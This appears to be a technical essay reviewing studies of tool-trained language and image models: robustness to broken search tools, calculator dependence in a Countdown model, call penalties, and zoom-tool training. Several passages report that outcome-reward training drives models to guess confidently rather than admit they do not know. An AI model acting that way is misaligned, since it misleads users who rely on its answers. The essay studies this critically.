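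The 3B CARL model's score on known questions depends on how strictly "known" is defined. When tools worked and the model could choose whether to call them, it scored 79.5 on questions the starting model had answered correctly at least once in five tries, and 88.9 on questions the starting model had answered correctly all five times. The broken-tool test has no such breakdown, so the losses on well-known questions could be smaller than the table shows. They could also be larger if the many half-known questions contribute lucky guesses that useless tool output doesn't affect.

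### The missing untrained model

The test includes neither a starting model nor a Search-R1 model, so it can show that CARL models hold up fairly well, but not that CARL training is the reason.

The nearest available comparison is *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026). Pandey sorted 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA by whether each untrained model could answer them alone, then added retrieved passages to the prompt. On questions the Qwen2.5 models could already answer, scores fell from 100 (by construction) to 48.8 at 7B and 46.4 at 3B. Those passages came from an ordinary search that found the answer in its top five results only 16 percent of the time. Passages chosen because they contained the answer also lowered the 7B model's score, to 58.4.

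CARL loses 6 points when given an irrelevant passage, compared with 51 in Pandey's experiment, but the two experiments differ in ways that all widen this gap. Pandey's models stored their weights in 4-bit precision, and their main prompt told them to answer from the passages. The scoring was stricter, so a right answer inside a longer sentence counted as wrong. The passages also stayed in view while the model answered. The prompt probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since telling the 3B model it could ignore the passages barely helped. Pandey's result makes it likely that an untrained model would lose more than CARL does, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the rewrite.

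The CARL paper also allows a partial comparison. On about 370 questions answerable from memory, the untrained 7B model scored 72.4 when it had working tools and was told to use them every time. The CARL model scored higher than that with garbled text, although on a different set of questions. An untrained model would therefore probably start the broken-tool test from a lower score, and the useful measurement would be how far its score fell.

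Adding Search-R1 would raise a different problem, because forcing a call changes some models' behavior more than others'. *AdaSearch* (2025) re-evaluated the released Search-R1 model and found that it searched on every question, so forcing a call changes nothing for that model. The 7B CARL model calls a tool on only 38.6 percent of questions answerable from memory, so the test mostly forces calls it would not have made.

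Models don't always call a tool when told to, either. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), a forced-call procedure raised one model's call rate on chemistry questions to at least 99 percent under every wording, but the other two models still often answered without calling the tool. Kumar and colleagues don't say how they enforced the call, or what the tool returned if the model tried a second search. If the model skipped the tool in some attempts, the losses they measured would be too small.

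### From forced calls to ordinary use

In ordinary use, a broken tool can only affect questions on which the model calls it, so a simple estimate of the overall loss is the call rate times the loss per call. The 7B model calls a tool on 38.6 percent of memory-answerable questions and loses 7.5 points per call when the tool returns garbled text, for an estimated loss of 0.386 × 7.5, or about 2.9 points. The 3B model calls a tool on 49.6 percent of such questions and loses 8.0 points per call, for an estimated loss of 0.496 × 8.0, or about 4.0 points.

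This estimate assumes that the model is no more likely to lose a correct answer on questions where it would choose to call the tool than on the rest. The 7B model would have called on about 77 of the 200. The loss in use would be 7.5 points if all 15 net losses fell among those 77, and zero if they all fell among the other 123. The true figure is probably above 2.9 points, because CARL models call more often on questions they answer less reliably. The 3B model called on 33.5 percent of the questions that the starting model got right five times out of five, compared with 49.6 percent under the looser rule.

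Call rates also depend on the prompt. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* found that Llama-3.1-8B's call rate on one set of tasks varied by 69 percentage points with the wording of the request. A call rate measured under one prompt may be a poor predictor of the rate under another.

A larger problem is that memory-answerable questions are a minority of the workload. Pandey estimates the overall effect of retrieval by weighting each kind of question by its share:

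net change = (share unknown × change on unknown) + (share known × change on known)

The same calculation works for a broken tool. Across the 1,500 questions from the three search benchmarks, the 7B CARL model was right on 42.2 percent. It was right on 87.0 percent of the roughly 370 that were memory-answerable, so it must have been right on about 28 percent of the other 1,130, nearly always after using a tool. If the search engine returned garbled text and the model could answer none of those 1,130 from memory, its overall score would fall by about 21 points. Losses on the memory-answerable questions would add less than one point to that drop, or less than two even if every forced-call loss carried over into ordinary use.

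The forced-call test therefore covers the questions on which a broken search engine reduces accuracy the least. We can't expect the model to stay as accurate on the others, so we should judge it there by whether it says that it has no answer.

### Questions that memory cannot answer

Kumar and colleagues tested each model on 200 questions that the starting model had missed in all five attempts without tools, but the tools worked in this test. They counted how often each model gave a confident wrong answer.

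| Model | 7B, confident wrong answers | 3B, confident wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no tools | 62% | 68% |
| Starting model, tools optional | 41% | 50% |
| Search-R1 (PPO) | 24% | 32% |
| CARL | 9% | 14% |

At 7B, CARL gave 18 confident wrong answers and Search-R1 gave 48. Unlike the losses in the forced-call test, this difference is too large to be due to chance, no matter how the individual answers changed. The paper attributes the difference to segment-level credit alone, though the rewriting of search results may again have contributed.

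On the main benchmarks, CARL was right on only about 28 percent of questions of this kind. If that holds for these 200, more than 60 percent of its responses were neither right nor among the 9 percent that were confidently wrong. They might be statements that it didn't know, hedged guesses or attempts that ended without an answer, but the paper doesn't break them down. It also doesn't repeat the count with broken tools, when a model has the most reason to report finding nothing and the most opportunity to invent an answer.

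Exact match could not detect such an admission anyway, because it gives zero to both "I don't know" and a wrong name. CARL's training used the same rule as its reward. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) works out what this encourages. If a right answer scores 1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −λ, answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50 percent when λ is 1. Exact match sets λ to zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than an admission.

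Models trained this way do seem to abstain much less often when they can't find an answer. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 recipe and tested it on questions whose supporting passages they had deleted from the search collection. The prompt allowed the model to abstain, which it did on 47 percent of these questions before training. Within 100 training steps, the rate had fallen to between 3 and 14 percent in three runs. *BAPO* (2026) likewise reports that search models trained with reinforcement learning almost never say "I don't know".

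CARL's reward gives the same incentive to guess, so its low rate of confident wrong answers is surprising and the missing breakdown matters more. The starting model's abstention also depended little on whether the evidence was available. Every model that Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was gone than when it was there, so much of what training removed was refusal to answer questions whose evidence was still available.

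## A small model that fails when its calculator is switched off

The CARL models scored about the same without tools as before training. A much smaller model, trained with a calculator that always worked, did far worse without it. Two students in a Stanford University course on reinforcement learning trained the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B to play the arithmetic game Countdown. The model solved 54.3 percent of puzzles with the calculator on and 3.6 percent with it off. A model trained without a calculator solved 36.8 percent.

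### The game and three training schedules

In Countdown, a player combines three or four numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to reach a target, using each number once. For the numbers 49, 41 and 73 and a target of 17, one answer is 49 + 41 − 73. The arithmetic is easy, but finding the right combination is hard, and a calculator can only check guesses.

To use the calculator, the model writes an expression between two markers, and the software inserts the result. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer in the right format gets 0.1, and an attempt with no answer gets 0. The training algorithm, which is related to GRPO, samples eight attempts per puzzle and scores each by its reward minus the average reward of the other seven.

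The students trained three models for 100 steps each. One always had the calculator and one never did. For the third, the chance of having it on any attempt at step t was

p(t) = max(0, 1 − t/67)

so about half the attempts at step 33 had a calculator, and none did after step 67. When the calculator is off, the software treats a call as ordinary text and nothing comes back.

The test used 50 new puzzles with 16 attempts at each. The "eight tries" columns estimate how often at least one of eight attempts is right.

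| Calculator during training | Off, one try | Off, eight tries | On, one try | On, eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on | 36.8% | 60.2% | 48.4% | 61.5% |
| Always on | 3.6% | 21.2% | 54.3% | 72.1% |
| Gradually withdrawn | 36.8% | 65.0% | 48.8% | 64.3% |

With the calculator off, the always-on model still wrote calls in about two thirds of its 800 attempts. The other two models wrote none.

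The 33-point gap is too large to come from the choice of puzzles, since the 95 percent intervals are about ±2 points for the always-on model and ±9 for the never-on model. But those intervals don't cover differences between training runs, and the students trained each model only once. The evidence is one course report on one tiny model. The report's footer is dated 2025, but it cites papers from April 2026, so the students must have finished it in April 2026 or later.

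Gradually withdrawing the calculator prevented the failure, but it hardly improved on never having one. When the calculator works, the always-on model beats the never-on model by 5.9 points on one try and 10.6 on eight. The withdrawn model kept 0.4 and 2.8 of those points, respectively, though the students say it kept most of the advantage. They also note that its average training reward kept rising after step 67, from 0.420 to 0.485. It was clearly learning without the calculator by then, but the never-on model did that for all 100 steps and reached the same score.

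### The habit came from imitation

Before this training, the small model almost never called the calculator, even with two worked examples in the prompt. The students therefore first trained it with SFT on 4,900 transcripts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is 14 times larger and called the calculator in about 47 percent of its attempts. All three models in the table started from the resulting checkpoint.

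The students do not report that checkpoint's score without a calculator, so their experiment cannot show whether always-on training preserved the model's ability to work without one. If the checkpoint already scored about 4 percent, the training did no damage but failed to remove a habit learned through imitation, whereas if it scored 30 percent, the training did great damage. The never-on model's reward at its first training step would nearly settle the question, because at that point it was the same checkpoint working without a calculator.

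Training with the calculator made the model more dependent on it than training without it did. The imitation stage also seems to have hurt performance, since a model that skipped it and was trained with the calculator always off scored 55.3 percent without the calculator, about 18 points more. With the calculator on, that model scored 58.8 percent, at least as well as the model trained to use it.

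In a second set of runs, the students used transcripts from the small model itself, and the resulting models averaged at most 0.22 calls per attempt when a calculator was available. Without the calculator, the always-on version scored 57.9 percent, compared with 55.1 percent for the never-on version. So having a calculator throughout reinforcement learning does not cause the failure unless the model also uses it.

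### Stuck, or unable to solve the puzzle?

The always-on model may be able to solve the puzzles without a calculator but get stuck when its calls get no reply. Or it may be unable to solve them even if it stopped making calls. The students favour the first explanation and cite a puzzle with the numbers 49, 41 and 73 and a target of 17. The model wrote a call for 73 − 49 − 41, then wrote "17" as a call more than 130 times until it ran out of space.

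The students say that the first call found the right value, but 73 − 49 − 41 is −17. The model probably copied 17 from the puzzle. It was stuck, but it also hadn't solved the puzzle, and a working calculator would have returned −17, not 17.

The overall numbers also suggest that being stuck is only part of the problem. The model got about 29 of its 800 attempts right. Even if all 29 were among the roughly 270 attempts in which it made no calls, it would have solved only about 11 percent of those, far below the never-on model's 36.8 percent. This isn't conclusive, because the model may have called the calculator mostly on puzzles it could otherwise have solved.

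Repeated chances explain the score of 21.2 percent over eight tries, so it is not in itself a sign of hidden skill. If the model had a 3.6 percent chance on every attempt, it would get at least one of eight right with probability 1 − 0.964⁸, or about 25 percent. The score shows that the model solved at least 11 of the 50 puzzles at least once. Some of those answers could be lucky guesses, since three numbers can be added and subtracted in only seven ways.

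The change of prompt may also have contributed. During training, the prompt described the calculator only when it was available, so the always-on model was never trained on a prompt without this description. The model whose calculator was withdrawn during training received such prompts more and more often.

The most direct test would block the marker that opens a calculator call, so the model has to continue in words. If its score rose to about 37 percent, the model had the skill all along. A gentler test would tell the model that it has no calculator, or answer each call with a message saying so.

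Brief retraining is another option. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that accuracy at one point in training cannot show whether knowledge is erased or only hidden. A new prompt or a little training on old examples can sometimes restore it. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) used retraining as a test after a model's accuracy on a first task fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 steps of training on a second task. The experimenters retrained the model on half of the first task's data, tested it on the other half, and concluded that it had kept most of the knowledge.

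That test works for separate facts because learning half of them does not teach the rest. In Countdown, practice on some puzzles improves play on others, so a model could recover by learning the skill anew. To check for this, the students would need to give the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning the same brief retraining and see whether the always-on model improved faster.

### Why a reward for right answers leads to more calls

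The students present their result as a collapse that Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) predicted in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*. That paper is mainly about how often models call tools, and it reports no such collapse. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to use a code interpreter with the ReTool recipe, which is imitation followed by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

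Their explanation compares the benefit of a call with its cost. A call is worth making when

P(right with call) − P(right without call) > (λ/R) × extra cost

where R is the reward for a right answer and λ is the price placed on effort. An outcome reward sets λ to zero, so even a gain of one in ten thousand justifies a call. This explains why calls increase, but it doesn't imply that the model loses the ability to work alone.

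Zeng and colleagues provide some evidence on that ability. For each model, they split the questions into simple and complex and report the model's average accuracy without tools on each group. Combining the two groups gives these overall scores.

| Model, no tools | GSM8K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.6% | 15.6% |
| The same after ReTool training | 85.8% | 3.7% |
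| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 95.4% | 16.0% |
| The same after ReTool training | 94.9% | 17.6% |

The 7B model seems to have lost some ability, though far less on GSM8K than the Countdown model's score might suggest. The AIME sets contain only 60 problems, so its drop there is about seven problems. The 32B model changed little on either test. Larger models may be less vulnerable, but this comparison covers only two sizes, and we can't separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning from these scores.

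The GSM8K score of CARL's 7B model barely changed, but the model had trained on GSM8K questions. Zeng and colleagues used a different set of maths problems for reinforcement learning.

Zeng and colleagues then continued training with a reward that took off 0.05 for each tool call when the answer was right. Across three benchmarks, the 7B model's calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 per question, and its accuracy fell from 51.9 to 50.8 percent. They ran this comparison with tools available, so it doesn't show whether training the model to make fewer calls restored any of its ability to work without tools.

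### Charging for calls on easy questions

A fixed charge also discourages calls on hard questions, where the model may need them. Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, charge only on questions that the model often gets right. The software samples 16 attempts per question and measures difficulty as the share that fail. If the difficulty is below 0.8, each correct attempt loses

λ · sin( (π/2) · N/4 )

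where N is the number of calls, up to a limit of four, and λ here sets the size of the charge. The first call costs 0.38λ and the fourth adds only 0.08λ, so the strongest pressure is to avoid calling at all.

Adding this penalty directly to GRPO's reward can make training strongly discourage a correct solution because of one calculator call. Suppose all 16 attempts are right and only one used the calculator, once. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, that attempt scores about −3.9 however small λ is.

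Fang and Sun therefore compute separate scores for correctness and efficiency, and limit the efficiency score according to the size of the correctness score. In a group with eight right and eight wrong attempts, a right attempt has a correctness score of +1. With their settings, efficiency can move this only between about +0.11 and +1.89, so it stays positive. When all the attempts are right, efficiency can change a score by no more than 0.00009.

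At 7 billion parameters, this cut tool calls on GSM8K from 0.83 per question under ordinary GRPO training to 0.02, while accuracy rose from 91.0 to 92.8 percent. On AIME 2024, calls fell from 2.02 to 1.45 and accuracy rose from 33.8 to 37.1 percent.

With no tool calls allowed, AdaTIR beat the GRPO model by 4.8 points on AIME 2024. That is encouraging, but it amounts to about one and a half of the test's 30 problems. Both models were also trained with tools, so the comparison does not test whether gains from that training survive without them.

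The starting model's published score on GSM8K would be a poor baseline. Fang and Sun report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 61.9 percent without tools, compared with 91.6 percent in the data from Zeng and colleagues. Much of the apparent gain from training may therefore come from a different prompt or answer format.

AdaTIR's tool-free test is also more forgiving than the Countdown one. When a model tries to call a tool, the software returns a message saying that the code was not run and that the model should continue reasoning and answer. Models could see the same message in training whenever they exceeded the four-call limit. A model that has learned to continue after a refusal is less likely to get stuck, so AdaTIR's result provides little evidence about what happens when a call gets no reply.

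Training a model to use tools less often can also make it use them too rarely. Fang and Sun sorted the errors made by AdaTIR and the GRPO model, excluding questions that were too hard for both. On GSM8K, 91.6 percent of AdaTIR's errors came from not using a tool when it needed one, compared with 32.8 percent for the GRPO model. The method also had little effect on search, reducing the searches made by Search-R1 at 3 billion parameters only from 1.00 to 0.95 per question.

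### Gradual withdrawal in larger models

In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested gradually withdrawing written advice instead of a tool. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do household tasks in a text game, with files of advice in its context. A model that had all the advice throughout training scored 12.3 points lower when they removed it. A model whose advice they gradually removed during training scored 1.6 points higher without it than with it.

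Reducing help gradually was not enough by itself, because the choice of which files to withdraw also mattered. In the successful version, the software regularly tested which files still helped and kept the most useful ones longest. When it chose files at random on the same schedule, the model lost 13.7 points without the advice.

*Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gradually withdrew real tools during the training of a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The tools read text, extracted data from charts and located objects. The chance that a tool call would run fell steadily to zero over the first 500 of 600 training steps. When a call did not run, the model wrote what it expected the tool to return and continued from there. The software ran the real tool out of the model's view and rewarded the model for closely matching its output.

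| Training method | Average score without tools |
|---|---|
| Never any tools in reinforcement learning | 70.8 |
| Charge for each tool call | 71.9 |
| Tools cut off at step 250 | 72.5 |
| Gradual withdrawal | 74.3 |

Gradual withdrawal did best, but much of the gain came from the extra teaching. Cui and colleagues also trained a version without that teaching, which consisted of a reward for matching the tool and a second signal that taught the model to reason as it would if it could see the real output. This version scored 72.1, only 1.3 points above the model that never had tools in reinforcement learning. This fits the Countdown result, where withdrawal without extra teaching gave no clear gain over never having a calculator.

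The image model kept writing tool requests after the software stopped answering them, but it had learned to supply the answers itself. Switching the tools off and removing their instructions from the prompt lowered its average accuracy by less than 1.6 percent in relative terms. Continuing to call missing tools therefore need not do much harm if the model can proceed without a reply.

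## Image models trained with a zoom tool: how much of the gain remains without it

Ma and colleagues report all the scores needed to measure gain transfer, whereas the CARL and Countdown experiments each lacked one. They trained two image models to zoom in on parts of a picture and tested them with and without the zoom tool throughout training. Most or all of the improvement remained without the tool. But models trained the same way without the tool reached almost the same tool-free scores, so the improvement seems to have come from practising the questions rather than from zooming.

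The models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which answer questions about pictures. To zoom, a model writes the coordinates of a rectangle, and the software adds an enlarged copy of that area to the transcript. Only Qwen3-VL's developers had already trained their model with this tool.

Ma and colleagues used GRPO with an outcome reward on about 15,000 questions, mostly about high-resolution images, with no bonus for zooming and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training updated each model's language component but not its image encoder. The questions in all six test benchmarks are about fine visual detail. In the tool-free test, the prompt did not mention the tool.

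### Two kinds of drift

Write A_free(t) for a checkpoint's accuracy without the tool after t training steps, and A_tool(t) for its accuracy with the tool available. Ma and colleagues then define

tool-free drift = A_free(t) − A_free(0)

G(t) = A_tool(t) − A_free(t)

tool-induced drift = G(t) − G(0)

The tool gap, G, is the difference in accuracy that the tool makes at one checkpoint. The two drifts add up to the total change in accuracy with the tool available, A_tool(t) − A_tool(0).

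The scores below are averages over the six benchmarks, in percent, with changes calculated before rounding.

| | Qwen2.5-VL, start | End | Change | Qwen3-VL, start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 48.4 | 63.4 | +15.0 | 53.0 | 69.3 | +16.3 |
| Tool available | 41.9 | 65.4 | +23.4 | 61.2 | 74.2 | +13.0 |
| Tool gap G | −6.4 | +2.0 | +8.4 | +8.2 | +4.9 | −3.3 |

Without the zoom tool, Qwen2.5-VL kept 15.0 points, or 64 percent, of its 23.4-point gain. Qwen3-VL's score without the tool rose more than its score with it. It still scored higher with the tool at the end of training, but by a smaller margin than at the start.

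Each of these scores has a 95 percent interval of about ±2.5 points, so the tool-free gains are far too large to come from the choice of test questions. The 3.3-point fall in Qwen3-VL's gap is less certain because it combines the errors of four scores.

Ma and colleagues sum up the balance in a single ratio, which came to 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. They plot both drifts over the whole of training and measure the area between each curve and zero, counting area below zero as positive:

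S_tool = area of tool-induced drift / (area of tool-free drift + area of tool-induced drift)

They conclude that tool-free improvement accounts for over 70 percent of what the models learned. This is not a share of the final gain, because S_tool is the same whether the tool gap widens or narrows by a given amount. Suppose tool-free accuracy is 10 points above its starting value throughout training. If the tool gap is 3 points wider than at the start, the gain with the tool is 13 points, and if it is 3 points narrower, the gain is 7. S_tool is 3/13, or 0.23, in both cases.

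The gap narrowed for Qwen3-VL. Tool-induced drift reduced its gain by 3.3 points, so its ratio of 0.22 cannot be the share of the gain that came from better tool use. For Qwen2.5-VL, the drift was positive and made up 36 percent of the gain at the end of training, slightly more than its ratio of 0.30 suggests. The ratio also need not match the final scores, because it covers all of training and rescales each benchmark by its largest change.

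### The same training without the tool

The tool-free gain might still have depended on training with the tool, because a model that has seen thousands of enlarged details could learn where to look in an ordinary picture. Ma and colleagues tested this by repeating the training without the tool.

| Final accuracy, no tool | Trained with the tool | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63.6 | 64.4 |
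| Qwen3-VL | 68.1 | 67.8 |

The differences are under one point and go in opposite directions. The paper gives Qwen3-VL's final tool-free score as 68.1 in this comparison and 69.3 in an appendix, a discrepancy larger than the differences themselves. Over all 21 checkpoints, the average absolute difference between the two kinds of training was just under 2 points.

Neither zoom model therefore shows tool dependence when compared with its starting model or with a model trained without the tool. By contrast, the Countdown model that always had a calculator ended 33 points below its counterpart. One likely reason for the difference is that the zoom models could answer many questions by looking at the whole picture, so they kept practising that during training.

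The control also makes gain transfer less meaningful here. The gain survived the tool's removal because the tool had not been needed to produce it. Some of the gain may also come from learning the answer format rather than from better vision or reasoning, since the reward counted only answers written inside a set marker and both kinds of training would have taught that format.

### A tool that helps training and then falls out of use

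Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, report a case in which a zoom tool may have helped a model learn even though the model almost stopped using it. They took Mini-o3, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B already trained to zoom, and trained it further on 1,200 questions about how objects in a photograph are arranged in space, such as which of two things a man is facing. Early in training, the model used the zoom tool in about 20 percent of its attempts. By step 80 that had fallen to about 2 percent, yet accuracy on 3DSRBench, a test of 5,250 such questions, rose from 54.5 to 59.2 percent.

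In a tool-banned version, the software blocked the model from writing the marker that opens a zoom request, in both training and testing. Kim and colleagues also tried a bonus for right answers that involved zooming, and an entropy term, which rewards the model for keeping its output varied. Entropy is −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, where p is each token's probability, and it is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The weight on this term was 0.03 × (0.9 − current entropy), or zero once entropy passed 0.9.

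| Training | Attempts that zoom, early → end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tool available | 20% → 2% | 59.2 |
| Tool banned | 0% | 58.1 |
| Tool available, bonus for zooming | 20% → 100% | 59.9 |
| Tool available, entropy term | 20% → 3% | 62.9 |
| Tool banned, entropy term | 0% | 57.8 |

Kim and colleagues compare the tool to scaffolding, meaning that the model needs it during training but not afterward. The model trained under the plain ban scored 1.1 points lower than the model trained with the tool, but this is weak support for their claim. They report no repeated training runs, and the model trained with the tool could still use it in the test. If that model used the zoom in 2 percent of its test attempts and would otherwise have got all of those wrong, its score without the tool would be 57.2, below that of the model trained under the ban.

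The runs with the entropy term are better evidence. Subtracting 3 points from their score of 62.9 in the same way leaves 59.9, still 2.1 above the run with zooming banned. The entropy term did not improve the model when zooming was banned, so variety alone does not explain the gain. Using the term for only the first 60 steps gave 62.5, which suggests that most of the benefit came while the model was still zooming fairly often.

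Where the model zoomed mattered more than how often. With the bonus it made about three times as many crops, but they clustered in the same places. The average overlap between two crops of one picture (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) was 0.56 with the bonus, 0.55 in ordinary training and 0.49 with the entropy term. In one photograph, the ordinary model kept zooming in on a man's upper body, while the entropy-trained model also zoomed in on the stroller the question was about.

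Kim and colleagues found the same ranking on questions about medical images, with a wider set of tools that included text reading and object detection. The scores were 46.3 for ordinary training, 47.2 with a bonus and 48.8 with the entropy term. They report no score for that test with the tools banned, so the results don't establish whether the tools were responsible.

All of these models started from Mini-o3, which had already learned to zoom. The ban therefore removed the tool from only the last stage of training. It also forced the model to stop zooming, which could have lowered accuracy by itself. Still, the two studies are compatible. Ma and colleagues, who used no entropy term, found that tool access did not improve tool-free scores, and Kim and colleagues found very little improvement without that term.

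### Answers fixed and answers broken

The models that Ma and colleagues trained with the tool also changed in how they handled it. The tool gap is a net figure and hides much of this, so they split it into four parts. Let S be the questions a checkpoint gets right without the tool, and F the ones it gets wrong. Tool-free accuracy is then P(S), the share of questions in S. With the tool available, accuracy is

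A_tool = P(F)·P(right | F) + P(S)·P(right | S)

Subtracting P(S), and using the fact that P(right | S) − 1 = −P(wrong | S), gives

G = P(F)·P(right | F) − P(S)·P(wrong | S)

The gap is therefore the failures that turn into right answers minus the successes that turn into wrong ones. Either change can happen with a call (c) or with no call (n), since describing the tool in the prompt can alter an answer by itself. Splitting both terms this way gives

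G = P(F)·P(c | F)·P(right | c, F)
 + P(F)·P(n | F)·P(right | n, F)
 − P(S)·P(c | S)·P(wrong | c, S)
 − P(S)·P(n | S)·P(wrong | n, S)

The counts below are invented, for a model tested on 1,000 questions before and after training.

| Invented counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 500 | 600 |
| Failures fixed after a call | 90 of 300 | 50 of 200 |
| Failures fixed without a call | 30 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
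| Successes broken after a call | 60 of 200 | 15 of 150 |
| Successes broken without a call | 30 of 300 | 25 of 450 |
| Right with the tool available | 530 | 630 |

Before training, the gap is 90 + 30 − 60 − 30 = 30 questions, or 3 points. After training, it is still 50 + 20 − 15 − 25 = 30 questions. The tool-induced drift is therefore zero, even though the tool now fixes and breaks far fewer answers.

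Each part is a product of three factors, which help explain why it changed. Failures fixed after a tool call fell from 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09 of all questions to 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05. The model had fewer failures left to fix, called the tool on a smaller share of them, and fixed a smaller share of those it called the tool on.

As training went on, having the tool available caused Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL to miss fewer of the questions they could answer correctly without it. For Qwen2.5-VL, most of this reduction came on questions where the model didn't call the tool, and for Qwen3-VL, on questions where it did. Calling the tool also became much less likely to make either model miss a question it could answer correctly alone.

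| Result of a call | Qwen2.5-VL, start | End | Qwen3-VL, start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks an answer the model gets right alone | 39.8% | 4.4% | 15.7% | 6.8% |
| Fixes an answer the model gets wrong alone | 9.7% | 13.2% | 41.1% | 36.6% |

The changes in the second row are small enough to be due to chance. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to keep the tool from harming their performance but did not master it.

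That may understate how much the model's zooming improved. The share of questions that Qwen3-VL missed without the tool fell from 47 to 31 percent, and the remaining ones were presumably harder. A model whose zooming had not improved should then get a smaller share of them right with the tool, so a steady rate could hide some progress. Ma and colleagues tried to allow for this. On the questions that each model had failed at the start, the rate at which tool calls led to right answers rose substantially, but by then the model could answer many of those questions without the tool. On the questions that it still failed without the tool, the rate hardly changed, but the mix of questions in that set kept changing as the set shrank during training. A cleaner test would take the questions that the model still failed without the tool at the end of training and compare how often the starting and final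 models answer them correctly by zooming.

Some answers also change for reasons unrelated to what a crop shows. Two PhD students and Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged whether the crop had been useful each time a call fixed a failure at the final checkpoint. They agreed that it had in 174 of 187 cases for Qwen3-VL, but in only 52 of 82 for Qwen2.5-VL. Many of the other 30 may have been corrected by chance. The fall in broken answers could also come partly from trained models changing their answers less often for any reason. Slightly rewording the tool-free prompt and counting the changed answers would give a baseline for how often answers change without a crop.

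### The failures that remained

To see what Qwen2.5-VL had not learned, Ma and colleagues looked at questions from three of the benchmarks that the model answered incorrectly without the tool both before and after training. With the tool, the trained model still got 370 of these questions wrong. It called the tool on 99 of them and not on the other 271. Two of the researchers labelled all 99 cases with a call and a random 100 of those without one.

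They judged that the model should have used the zoom tool in 82 of the 100 cases where it didn't. Of the 99 cases where it did, it cropped the wrong area in 52. In another 37, the crop showed what was needed, but the model still answered wrongly. In the last 10, the detail was still hard to make out after zooming.

If the sample is typical, about 222 of the 370 failures were missed opportunities to zoom. Across all six benchmarks, the final model's zoom calls fixed about 13 percent of its failures. At that rate, zooming in all 222 cases would have fixed only about 29.

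Simply rewarding tool calls doesn't solve this. Ma and colleagues trained another version of Qwen2.5-VL with a bonus of 0.1 for each right answer that involved a call. It then called the tool far more often, both on questions it could answer without the tool and on those it couldn't. Its calls corrected more wrong answers but also made more right answers wrong.

### Describing a tool and then blocking it

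The tool-free scores above come from a prompt that never mentioned zooming. Ma and colleagues also tested the starting models with a prompt that described the tool, but the software blocked its use.

| Starting model | Tool not mentioned | Described but blocked | Described and working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.4 | 42.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.0 | 40.0 | 61.2 |

Qwen2.5-VL scored 5.8 points lower, and Qwen3-VL 13.0 points lower, when the tool was blocked than when it was not mentioned. On VStar, one of the six benchmarks, Qwen3-VL fell from 82.7 to 57.1. Ma and colleagues attribute these losses to the tool schema. The tool's description may distract the model, but the model may also do worse because it tries to call the tool and gets no result.

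For Qwen2.5-VL, distraction seems the likelier cause, because its score did not rise when its calls were allowed to run. The model started out scoring 6.4 points lower with the tool than without it, so most of its 8.4-point tool-induced gain came from removing that deficit. A prompt with a blocked tool had produced almost the same deficit. Qwen3-VL scored 21 points higher with a working tool than with a blocked one. Its developers had trained it to zoom, so much of its loss may have come from the blocked calls themselves.

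Before training, the tool adds 8 points to Qwen3-VL's score compared with a prompt that leaves it out, and 21 points compared with a blocked tool. The choice of comparison could also reverse the conclusion about whether the gain from training survives without the tool. The trained Qwen3-VL scored 69.3 when the prompt didn't mention the tool. If blocking the tool still lowered its score by 13 points, it would score 56.3 with the tool blocked. Comparing that with the starting model's 53.0, measured without mention of the tool, would suggest that about 3 points of the gain had survived. Leaving the tool out of the prompt for both models gives a gain of 16 points.

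Ma and colleagues report scores with the tool blocked only for the starting models, so how much blocking it lowers accuracy after training is unknown. The drop probably shrank for Qwen2.5-VL. When the prompt described the tool but the model didn't call it, the model became less likely over training to miss questions it otherwise answered correctly.

### What a gap in a frontier model's scores can mean

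Developers of leading models often publish scores with and without tools on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. R&D World (2026) compiled the scores of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview from the developers' documents. Vellum, a software company, reproduced the scores of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, and Anthropic released an upgrade in November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

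| Model | No tools | With tools | Tool gap | Gap as a share of tool-free failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 18% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 16% |
| Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18% |
| Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 | 14% |
| Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 | 10% |

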